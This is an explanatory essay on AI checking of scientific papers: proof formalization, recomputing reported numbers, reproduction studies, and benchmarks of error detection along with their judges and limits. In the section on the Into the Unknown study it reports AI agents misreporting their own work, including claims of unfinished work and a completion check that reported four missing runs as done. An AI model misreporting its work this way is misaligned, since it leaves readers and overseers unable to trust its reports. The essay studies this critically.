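A program can help with the first two, but the third takes a reader who understands both versions. Suppose a paper's theorem is that √n is irrational for every whole number n that isn't a perfect square, and the formal statement covers only prime n. The lemma then applies in every case, and Lean accepts the proof. The certificate is genuine, but the paper's claim about √12 still has no proof. A reader would have to compare the two statements to notice the missing cases. In research mathematics this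 comparison can be harder, because a one-line statement may rely on dozens of definitions that also have to match.

Even a perfect match covers only the theorem. The K2 Team points out that a mathematics paper's text can overstate what its results show, and that a formal check will miss this. For example, Lean could certify the theorem in the invented paper, but the conclusion that misapplies it still wouldn't follow.

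The other limit is the effort that formalization takes. Barkallah and colleagues note that the formal libraries still lack much of what modern research needs, and that experts can take months or years to formalize a research result. Models are changing this quickly. In a November 2026 headline, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, credited AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs with changing the field.

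### One sign error, three manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an internal model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions a protocol for revising the papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a single sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and invalidated a construction that the other two relied on.

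This is the same kind of failure as in the proof about √12, except that the error spread across papers. A referee who received only one of the two dependent manuscripts could have checked every line and found nothing wrong, because the error was in the first manuscript, where the construction came from. A proper check of that manuscript would have caught the error affecting all three.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The Chinese finance site 金融界 (Jinrongjie) reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) that the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and the replacement of an outdated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly, and withdraws a paper when it can't repair it. A withdrawal means that nobody can yet close the gap in the proof,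 not that the theorem is false.

The 17 changed manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, because few people could have read much of the release in such a short time.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. The withdrawn arguments were presumably not among them, since Lean would reject a proof broken by a sign error. But as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mathematicians only needed to check the statements and underlying definitions for the certified results, but somebody still had to read the proofs of the others.

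## What the text of a paper cannot show

An empirical paper reports work that happened elsewhere, so a reader who has only the text must take most of that work on trust. This is different from a mathematical proof, which is all on the page apart from the results it cites.

Three variations on the invented paper show what such a reader can't check:

- The authors leave out the sentence about the forty combinations. They still chose the settings on the test photographs, but nothing in the paper points to it.
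- The authors report 82 errors, and a reader wants to confirm the number. Anyone can recompute the 18% from 82 and 100. Recomputing the 82 takes the program's answer for every photograph, which the paper doesn't include.
- The authors' code trains the program on some of the test photographs, although they write that it saw none of them. The text is consistent but wrong about what happened.

### Why a missing sentence is hard to notice

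A missing sentence is harder to notice than a wrong one, which usually conflicts with a table, a definition or a fact the reader knows. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what a paper of this kind should contain and check whether it's all there. The reader also has to know which omissions matter, because every paper leaves out most of the work behind it.

The best evidence on how models handle this comes from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, in which Paul Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of other studies) requires. Another, in a different paper, removed the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated.

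The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, a larger gain from pooling than Nguyen and colleagues found. The seven errors they all missed were omissions.

In one case, Litvak removed the authors' statements about pre-registration, which means filing a plan of the analysis before collecting the data, and their assurance that they had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the ones that worked, much as in Appendix C. No system raised this possibility, though Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would. But the shortened paper contains no false statement, and many sound papers lack such assurances. The right response is to ask the authors about the possibility,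 so it is partly understandable that a model looking for errors would not raise it.

Seven cases is also a small sample, and Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were omissions. If 50 were, seven errors picked at random would all be omissions only about 0.6% of the time. If 80 were, this would happen about 20% of the time, so the pattern could easily be luck. Litvak also checked only some of the errors and scores by hand.

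Litvak connects the result with AbsenceBench, a test that Harvey Yiyun Fu and colleagues published in 2025. They gave models a document and a copy with some parts removed, and asked what was missing. Models did badly, although an ordinary file-comparison program can do this. One possible reason is that a gap contains no text for a model to look up, so the model has to check whether each part of the original has a counterpart in the copy. The systems in Litvak's test had a harder task, since they saw only the shortened paper and had to infer what else belonged in it. Current models may be better than those of 2025 at comparing two versions, but they would still need the original to do so.

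A checklist of what a paper should report might help, because a language model could then search the text for each item. The model would still miss the omission of anything that nobody had thought to list.

### Recomputing numbers and looking them up

Readers can test some numbers from the text alone. If twenty people each give a whole-number rating, their mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible. The GRIM test is based on this idea. Statcheck recomputes p-values from the test statistics printed with them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, cite a run of statcheck on roughly 250,000 p-values that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Both tools test only whether the printed numbers are consistent with each other.

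Someone who has the raw data can go further. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, present a tool for papers that AI agents write from their own experimental files. For each number it types, the agent also writes a recipe, a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data. PaperAnchor runs the recipe and accepts the number if

|recipe's value − printed value| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

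where d is the number of decimal places printed. The recipe must read data files that existed before the writing began, and it may not contain the printed value. For the 82 in the invented paper, a recipe would compare the program's label for each photograph with the correct one and count the mismatches. If it counted 92, PaperAnchor would reject the 82.

A simpler check is to look for the printed number among the stored results. To compare the two checks, Nguyen and Bagci randomly sampled 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. Two models audited the sample independently and agreed that 13 numbers were wrong and 193 were right. People then recomputed 122 of the 300 by hand, including all the suspicious ones, and found 16 errors.

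| Check | Caught, of the models' 13 errors | Flagged, of 193 correct numbers | Caught, of the 16 errors people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up stored values | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Recomputing from a recipe | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 16 | 12 |

The audit's figures depend on a cutoff that Nguyen and Bagci set after seeing the results. The audit and the recipes missed different errors, so together they caught all 16.

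Searching a project's files for a reported number fails as a check in two ways. The agents computed many correct numbers from raw files that nobody had summarized, so a search had no stored value to match. The files can also hold hundreds of thousands of values, so a wrong number often matches one by accident. One agent reported a difference of 48 percentage points when the data showed 48 episodes out of 200, or 24 points. A search for 48 might well match the episode count and miss the error.

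Recomputing missed two errors because the recipes calculated slightly different quantities than the sentences referred to. One recipe counted 14 data series, but the sentence referred to the 12 distinct ones, since two were variants of others. Recomputing would also miss the error in Appendix C, because the count of 82 is correct.

The check also has to run automatically. In another experiment, an agent revised 24 papers containing up to six planted errors each. About three errors per paper remained when the agent had no check, and about as many when calling the check was optional. None remained when PaperAnchor ran automatically after each edit, even when the agent was told not to weaken the paper's headline results. Authors can use such a check while they write, but a later reader who has only the PDF cannot.

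### Wrong numbers and review scores

Nguyen and Bagci also tested reviewers that had only the text. Three Claude models reviewed 60 recent papers, each in several versions. Changing five numbers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For the two smaller models, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. Deleting the five numbers lowered the score slightly less than changing them did.

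More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but this count includes any review whose summary repeats a wrong number as a genuine result. Nguyen and Bagci's inference that the models noticed the errors is therefore doubtful, and some of the small drops in score may reflect errors they missed.

An extreme version of the test shows more clearly that the score doesn't depend much on a paper's evidence. Removing the entire experiments section and every table lowered the score by about 6 points with Claude Opus 5.5, about 2.5 with Sonnet 5.5, and not at all with Haiku 5.5.

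### Code and records that differ from the paper

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, is the largest test of AI-written papers against their records. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine AI agents attempted each follow-up, producing 135 papers with code and logs. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers against conditions the scientists had approved, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the description didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Many papers had several of these faults.

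In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch program included them at only one size. Claude then wrote a completion check that used the launch program's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. A reader would need the original plan to notice that they were missing.

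A paper failed if it broke a single integrity condition, but 104 of the 114 papers that failed would still have failed if meeting 90% of the conditions had been enough. The choice of judge matters more. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents, and it wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, though both judges ranked the agents, grouped by developer, in the same order.

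Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. Checking only whether a value appears in the files therefore accepts 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. For example, one agent reported a result of 0.1000, which appears 24 times in its files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

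Their own program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the stored value. It repeats the comparison for up to ten slightly different numbers, and accepts the real one only if it scores higher than all of them. Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the program accepted. But the program accepted only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so failing to verify a number is weak evidence that it is false.

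Papers written by people also differ from their code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a language model to compare 100 papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, with their code. Thirteen papers had no retrievable code. In the other 87, the system reported 609 discrepancies, mostly incomplete code and methods that differed from their description. Researchers checked 120 of these discrepancies and judged only 1.7% incorrect. The system found the code behind every result it traced in just 8% of the papers. The results whose code it didn't find may still be right, but an outsider can't confirm them from what the authors released.

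### When a result fails to reproduce

Running the code is a stronger check than reading it. In July 2026, the research-review company SAI published an attempt to do this for the 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. Its system downloaded code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the output with each paper's claims. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims for 34 papers, and more than 80% for only 8. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), another Chinese article, gives the same 34 and 8, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. On either count, about a third of the papers passed the 40% mark and about one in twelve passed 80%.

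The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, but this doesn't mean that most of the claims are false. The median rises to between 42% and 50% without the experiments that SAI never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware to run. Some of the remaining failures came from missing files, incomplete instructions or software that no longer works. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, whether or not the claims are true.

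Other cases are stronger evidence of a fault. One paper's main selling point was that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Either the claim is wrong or the released version isn't the one the paper describes. Another paper has a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its code includes neither that model nor any script that could produce the scores. The scores therefore have no support that an outsider can check, though they may still be correct.

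A larger effort shows that the result can depend on who runs the experiment. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. When one team confirms a claim and another refutes it, at least one of them made a mistake or tested something different from what the authors did. A failed attempt counts against a claim only if it repeated the authors' procedure closely enough and the results differed by more than chance would explain.

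Few readers could afford to fully rerun one of these papers. 机器之心 reports SAI's estimate that the median cost is about $8,900. The estimate exceeds $100,000 for 17 papers and approaches $2.2 million for the most expensive.

### Fabricated but consistent papers

An honest mistake often makes a paper inconsistent, such as when a table does not match the text, but someone who invents results can make every part consistent. A reader who accepts the reported observations would then correctly judge that the conclusion follows, even though none of the observations were made.

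Nguyen and Bagci cite earlier work in which language models acting as reviewers accepted fabricated papers at high rates, even after raising concerns about their integrity. Giving those concerns more weight would help the models reject such papers, but if a fabricated paper is fully consistent, they would find no sign of fabrication in its text.

Access to the data may not help either. If the data are invented too, recomputing the results will confirm every number. Detecting the fabrication takes evidence that the fabricator doesn't control, such as instrument records, the accounts of people who were there, or an independent repetition of the work. A failed repetition would raise doubts, but it could also have any of the innocent causes that SAI ran into.

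## What detection scores measure

In 2025, two groups of researchers tested the same version of OpenAI's o3 model on papers whose authors had admitted to serious errors. The model found about a fifth of the errors in one test and about half in the other. In two tests published in the autumn of 2026, newer systems reached 99%. Models improved a great deal in between, but part of the range must come from the tests, because the same model got both of the 2025 scores.

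### Errors that authors made themselves

o3 found a fifth of the errors in SPOT, a benchmark that Son and colleagues built from errors acknowledged by the papers' own authors. They drew on withdrawal notes from arXiv and comments from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published papers. More than 27,000 of these pointed to a specific place in a paper. They dropped errors that the authors had not confirmed and errors that a reader could detect only with outside material, such as an image reused from another paper. They also dropped older papers, which the models might have seen in training. That left 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 had led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

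Ten models received the text and images of each paper and listed every error they found. A reported error counted only if the model gave the right location and GPT-4.1 judged that it matched a known error. The best model, o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next with a recall of 10.1%, and several models scored close to zero.

The precision is partly a result of the design. Together, the two figures imply that o3 made nearly four reports per paper:

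errors found ≈ 21.1% × 91 ≈ 19.2

reports made ≈ 19.2 / 6.1% ≈ 315

76 of the 83 papers have only one known error. If o3 had reported the same number of errors and they had included all 91 known ones, its precision would still have been only 29%. Any real error outside those 91 counted as a false alarm, although Son and colleagues thought such cases very unlikely after reviewing some of the output with experts.

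The recall is an average over very different tasks. Duplicated or manipulated images make up 27 of the 91 errors, and o3 found none of them, even with four runs pooled. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44% of them with four runs pooled. On the 48 errors that don't involve figures, o3's recall was 34.6%. It found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs with four runs pooled.

The other test of o3 comes from Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*. They started with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of critical errors. Many of the withdrawal notes were too vague to use as an answer key, such as "This paper has been withdrawn due to some mistakes". Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out 2,190 notes that seemed to specify the error. A manual check reduced these to 1,225, partly by removing errors that the manuscript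 alone was unlikely to reveal, such as a bug in the code or a mistake in a cited paper. The remaining fifth of the original cases may be easier than average, since an author who can name the error in a sentence has probably made a fairly definite mistake.

Zhang and Abernethy tested five models on 245 of these papers, about half of them in mathematics, and let each model list up to five problems per paper. Their general instruction did not name error types to look for. o3 found the known error in 48.2% of the papers when it read the PDF and 50.6% when it read the source text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 11.0% of the PDFs and 24.1% of the source texts. Claude reported no problems in 65% of the PDFs, so its low PDF score may be partly due to difficulty reading the files.

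A report counted in this test only if Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both judged that it matched the authors' note. For the same reports, o3's score on the PDFs would have been 50.2% with o3 as the only judge and 80.4% with Gemini as the only judge. Gemini was lenient where a human marker probably would not be. In one case, according to the note, the error was in equation 13, but the criticism in the report was of an unnumbered equation. Gemini called it "extremely likely" that they were the same.

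The different mix of errors explains much of the gap between o3's two scores. Without the errors that involve figures, its recall on SPOT rises from 21.1% to 34.6%. The rest of the gap could come partly from chance, since o3's SPOT score varied by about seven points between runs, and partly from SPOT's requirement that the location match.

### Why planted errors can be easier

Natural errors with clear descriptions are scarce. Filtering 27,000 notes and comments for them left 83 papers. Testers can plant as many errors as they want, in known places, but the edits can leave traces.

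In the invented paper, the authors chose their settings on the test photographs, and the rest of the paper is consistent with that. To detect this natural error, a model has to know that choosing settings this way makes the test result look better than it is. Suppose a tester had instead taken a sound paper, whose authors chose the settings on 500 separate photographs, and edited Appendix C to say that they used the test photographs. If the data section still described the 500, a model could report the contradiction without understanding why the choice of photographs matters.

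A tester can remove such traces by changing every passage that the error affects. Xi and colleagues had models make some of these changes for FLAWS.

Natural errors are a biased sample too. Their authors overlooked them, which suggests that they are hard to see, but someone later noticed them, so the sample leaves out the hardest ones. A score on either kind of error is therefore a doubtful estimate of the share of all errors in the literature that a model would find.

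### Economics papers and the CRED codebook

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report the largest recorded improvement. Between January and April 2026, their project at the University of Zurich used AI to produce 1,000 economics papers, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or a law. Paying experts to check them all would have cost too much, so the researchers needed to know how far they could trust models to do it.

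They first wrote the CRED codebook ("Classification of Research Errors and Defects"), which classifies the errors that such papers can contain. They don't claim that it covers everything, and they compare it to the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors have revised many times. They then measured how often 80 configurations, meaning models with particular settings and supporting programs, detected a known error of a type listed in the codebook. The main results are for papers with one such error each, which suggests that the errors were planted.

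In February 2026, the best models found about 83% of errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%, so the share of missed errors had fallen from about 17% to 1% in five months.

This 99% covers only the kinds of errors that the codebook includes. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott describe their results as measuring detection "given an error classification scheme", which could mean that the models had the codebook while they read, or only that it determined which errors counted. The score would be more impressive if the models didn't have the codebook, because they would have had to think of the possible errors themselves instead of checking for each one listed.

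Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error, possibly because models stop searching after they find one. The test with two errors per paper covered 18 configurations and left out some of the newest models, so the decline may be smaller for the top-scoring current models.

How much a decline matters depends on what the check is for. Suppose a paper has two errors that each invalidate its conclusion, and a model has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. It will find at least one 99% of the time, which is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. But it will find both only 81% of the time, and if it misses one, an author who fixes only the reported error will still have an unsupported conclusion.

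Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the models' confidence scores were poorly calibrated. When scores are well calibrated, about 90% of judgments made with 90% confidence are right, so a user could accept the confident judgments and send the others to an expert. The scores in this test were too unreliable for deciding when to skip human review.

They measured precision in a separate study, in which a human expert judged the reported errors. That study used Codex 5.5 on a high reasoning setting, which had the best recall when they chose it. Its precision can't be combined with the 99% recall of a newer system, which might have gained recall partly by reporting more problems.

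Checking has also become much cheaper. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of mostly open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were particularly good value. In June 2025, Zhang and Abernethy estimated that a single pass with o3 already cost only about six cents per paper.

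### Reports of clinical trials

The other score of 99% comes from medicine. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint comparing 15 models with human referees. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article for the Russian science outlet N+1, describes two sets of manuscripts: an older set from an experiment with 607 referees, and a newer set of randomized trials published in 2026. Both sets contain the same 14 types of methodological error.

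Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish article on the same preprint, says the older experiment, from 2008, used three papers with planted errors, such as a faulty method of randomly assigning patients. The referees, who didn't know about the errors, found about 27% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% in the older papers and up to 99% in the newer ones. According to Гоменюк, the 99% refers to serious errors. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, GPT-6 Luna 86%, and the weakest model 53%.

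The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes on average to review manuscripts. Гоменюк doesn't specify whether they received the complete text. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, compared each review with a fixed answer key without knowing which model had written the review. Both judges come from Anthropic, as does the top-scoring model. The fixed key leaves them less room for favoritism, but the results for o3 show how much the choice of judge can matter even with an answer to compare against.

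The human figure is plausible. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, a study of how models check trial reports against a reporting standard, cites earlier research in which referees found only three of nine major planted errors and 16% found none. That research may be the same experiment that produced the human figure, so it may not be independent confirmation.

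Comparing a model with one referee is somewhat unfair to the human side, because journals usually ask several. If three referees each found 27% of the errors independently, together they would find

1 − 0.73³ ≈ 61%

This is probably too generous, since referees are likely to notice the same conspicuous errors, but it is still well below what the best models found.

Another worry is that a model could score well by making the same stock complaints about every trial. A review that always objects to the randomization will match the answer key whenever the randomization is faulty. Suppose a model detects an error of some type with probability r, and otherwise raises that complaint anyway with probability q. Its score will be

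score = r + (1 − r) × q

A score of 99% would greatly overstate how many errors a model detects only if the model also made the same complaint about a very large share of sound papers. Even if it did so for half of them, it would still really be detecting 98% of the errors. Lower scores can be more misleading. A model that scored 53% but made the complaint about 30% of sound papers would really be detecting only about a third of the errors. Researchers could estimate how often models make false complaints by giving them unaltered versions of the same papers.

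### The tests side by side

Not all detection scores were high, even in October 2026. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models, two of them open-weight, wrote peer-review reports on the articles and detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

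The table compares this test with the others. MathErrataBench is the K2 Team's collection of errors in mathematics papers.

| Test | Errors | Known errors per paper | What the model had to produce | What counted as a match | Date of models | Best recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues (SPOT) | Natural | 1.1 | Every error, with its location | Right location, and GPT-4.1 judged it the same error | Up to spring 2025 | 21% |
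| Zhang and Abernethy | Natural | 1 | Up to five critical problems | Two models agreed that a report matched the authors' note | Spring 2025 | 51% |
| Xi and colleagues (FLAWS) | Planted | 1 | Up to ten passages with serious errors | Right passage, whatever the explanation | 2025 | 39% |
| K2 Team (MathErrataBench) | Mostly natural | 3.6 | Issues, with location, explanation and severity | GPT-5.6 Luna matched a report to a known issue | 2026 | 77% |
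| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (CRED) | Apparently planted | 1 | Errors covered by the codebook | Detection of the known codebook error | Early 2025 to July 2026 | 99% |
| Clinical trials, from Гоменюк | Planted | Drawn from 14 types | A review | Two models compared the review with a fixed key | 2026 | 99% |
| Hamroun | Planted | 1 | A peer-review report | Detection of the planted flaw | 2026 | 61% |

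In both Hamroun's test and the clinical comparison, models reviewed articles from 2026 that contained planted errors, yet the best scores are almost 40 points apart. The two tests used different models and different kinds of errors. Hamroun's errors were specific to each article's field, while the clinical trials contained 14 standard types that apply to almost any trial. Knowing what can go wrong in a randomized trial gives a good idea of what to look for in the clinical test, but Hamroun's articles come from across the sciences, so finding their errors would require much wider knowledge.

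Different ways of counting can also make scores look closer than they are. In Zhang and Abernethy's test, o3 found the one known error in 51% of papers, with up to five reports allowed. On MathErrataBench, GPT-6 Astra found 77% of all known issues, many of them minor, with no limit on the number of reports.

### Errors that models write and models find

Some tests use planted errors that language models wrote, which could bias the scores in either direction. Scores may be too high if models easily recognize the kinds of mistake that models invent. They may be too low if the tested model shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the errors, or if the test's makers removed the errors it could detect.

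FLAWS shows this last effect. It kept an error only if the model that wrote it had searched for it and missed it. GPT-5 found 44% of the errors kept from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its overall score implies that it found only about 31% of its own. Because of this filtering, the lower figure doesn't mean that models are worse at noticing their own kind of mistake.

People planted the errors in the clinical comparison's older set long before current language models existed, so familiarity with model-written errors can't explain why Opus 5.5 found 96% of them. That set contains only three manuscripts, though, so the figure covers few distinct errors.

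### Papers that the models may have seen

A model may also have read about the errors in those three manuscripts during training, because the 2008 experiment has been public for years. The researchers added the newer set to reduce this risk, and Opus 5.5 did slightly better on it. Memorizing the old answers can't explain its score on the new papers, but the model could still have learned the 14 types of error from the published experiment.

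Memory can help a model detect errors in two ways. With a natural error, the model's training data may include the correction or withdrawal note. Zhang and Abernethy turned off web search so that models couldn't look the notes up, but the papers they tested date from 2007 to 2024, and many were probably in the training data. They doubt that this mattered much, because each document appears only a few times in training among an enormous number of others. With a planted error, the training data may include the original paper, so the model could detect the error by comparing the two versions instead of checking whether the argument holds.

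OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that a widely used coding benchmark had leaked into training data and no longer measured progress well. Hamroun used articles from 2026, which offers some protection against this, since models trained before an article appeared can't have memorized it.

### Real errors that nobody labelled

All these scores measure the share of known errors that a model detects, but papers also contain unknown ones. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, summarizes an audit in which auditors found substantive coding errors in 26 of 110 published articles in economics and political science. A reader couldn't detect many of these errors from the text alone, but they show that testers can't assume a published article is error-free. A model gets no credit for reporting errors that the testers don't know about.

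Zhang and Abernethy's results give a rough idea of how many reports this might affect. They had the two judges read the papers and decide if each of o3's reports described a real problem, whether or not the authors had mentioned it. The judges agreed that 350 did. o3 had found the known error in about 118 of the 245 papers, so if one accepted report in each of those papers described the known error, about 230 described other problems, or about two for each known error found. No expert checked these judgments, and the judges disagreed widely. Gemini accepted 55% of o3's reports, while o3 itself accepted only 37%.

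Unlabelled errors can make recall misleading as well. Suppose a paper has one known error and three that nobody has noticed. A model that finds only the known error gets a recall of 100%, although it has found one of the four errors. This matters most for natural errors, because people label the ones they notice, and a model may tend to detect the same ones.

### How much of the range is progress

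Some comparisons change one thing and hold most of the others fixed, which helps to separate the causes:

- Newer models, same test: the best recall on CRED rose by about 70 points in eighteen months.
- Different test, same model: o3 scored 27 to 30 points higher on the withdrawn papers than on SPOT.
- Different judge, same reports: o3's score on the withdrawn papers changed by 30 points.
- Different model, same papers and request: the gap between the best and worst models was 43.5 points in Hamroun's test. Torres notes a gap of 50 points in the astrophysics and machine-learning benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues.

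The improvement from older to newer systems is therefore the largest measured effect, and a test from early 2025 is a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The CRED comparison covers models together with their settings and supporting programs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the models. But users run those settings and programs too, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott applied the same codebook to old and new systems.

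The evidence is much weaker on how far planted errors inflate the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the model that Codex 5.6 Sol uses, found 54% of all the known issues on MathErrataBench and 83% of the serious ones. Both figures are well below 99%, and the date of the model can't explain the difference. But the tests also differ in field, in the number of errors per paper and in how the model ran, so the gap doesn't show that planting inflates scores. GPT-6 Astra's 96% on serious issues suggests that natural errors, at least in mathematics, can be about as easy to detect as planted ones. But results in mathematics don't indicate how well models detect duplicated images and mismatched data, which make up about half of SPOT.

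A high score on SPOT would be hard to interpret for current models. Son and colleagues chose papers recent enough to be new to the models of early 2025, but later models may have been trained on those papers and on the corrections and retractions. A fair repetition would need a new set of errors that authors admitted only after the models' training ended.

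## False alarms and the judgment of severity

Most of the scores above measure recall, which doesn't count false alarms. A model can find nearly every error in a set of papers even if most of the problems it reports aren't real errors.

Suppose someone checks 100 papers, 10 of which contain one invalidating error each. The model has a recall of 90% and raises two false alarms per paper. It finds 9 of the 10 errors and also reports 200 problems that don't exist, so only 9 of the 209 entries on its list are real. If b is the average number of invalidating errors per paper, R the recall and F the number of false alarms per paper, then

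Precision = bR / (bR + F)

which here is 0.09 / 2.09, or about 4.3%. Perfect recall would add one more real error and raise the precision only to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarms to one for every ten papers would raise it to 47%. When errors are rare, the number of false alarms matters far more than the last few points of recall.

A second round of checking can shorten the list, but it can also discard real errors. If it removed 90% of the false alarms and 20% of the real errors, about 27 entries would remain, 7 of them real. An author checking a draft might prefer the long list, while a journal about to contact authors would want the short one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the model's own confidence poorly calibrated on CRED, which makes it an unreliable filter.

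### False, trivial and overstated findings

The calculation treats every report as either an invalidating error or a false alarm. Real lists also include reports that are neither, as three possible reports on the invented paper show.

One report might contain the false objection that the abstract should say 1.8% instead of 18%, because the error rate fell from 10% to 8.2%. The rate did fall by 1.8 percentage points, but the 18% refers to the number of errors, which fell from 100 to 82. Another report might contain a correct but trivial objection about the misprint in the training time.

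Reports are hardest to deal with when the model identifies a real flaw but overstates its severity. Suppose the model writes that the loss has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply and the 18% improvement has no support. The theorem indeed doesn't apply, which invalidates the claim that it explains the results. But the 18% comes from counting errors on photographs and doesn't depend on the theorem. A reader who confirms the flaw in the theorem's use may also accept the conclusion about the improvement without checking it.

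### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and the journal TMLR. The checker first listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid derivations and inconsistent numbers. In a second call to the model, it rechecked each item, removed those it judged to be false alarms, and marked any that might be substantive. They defined a substantive mistake as one that could change some of the results, alter how readers interpret them, or cause confusion that isn't obvious.

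An error is invalidating if correcting it leaves a central claim false or unsupported. The standard for a substantive error is looser. For example, one paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. Both the checker and the human reviewer classed the mistake as substantive because it could mislead readers, though correcting the number might not change any result.

The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and at least one potentially substantive mistake in about 27%. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't explain the rise, because a similar one appeared when the checker was given only the first ten pages. These counts include false alarms and leave out mistakes the checker missed. In a separate test, it found 60% of 90 errors planted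 in five of the researchers' own papers.

To measure precision, the researchers took 60 papers in which the checker had marked something as substantive and reviewed all 316 reports. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. That leaves a little under one false alarm per paper, which is much better than in the calculation above. However, the researchers judged the reports themselves, and precision may be different for papers without a substantive mark.

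The 83.2% also counts real mistakes of any size. The researchers judged that only 86 of the 316 reports (27%) described a mistake that was both real and substantive, even though the papers had been selected because they probably contained one.

Many false alarms came from converting the PDF to text. In one paper, the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker flagged a convergence rate that was correct in the PDF. In another, it lost the indentation of an algorithm, so an "else" seemed to belong to the wrong "if". Other false alarms came from unusual notation. One paper used the letter Z for a list of probabilities and defined it precisely, but the checker treated Z as something else, perhaps because Z more often stands for a different quantity. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

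The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes and found no immediate fix for the other 33. The researchers accepted 157 of the fixes, or 76% of those proposed and 65% of all 240 mistakes. An author who accepted every fix would therefore have made a bad correction about a quarter of the time.

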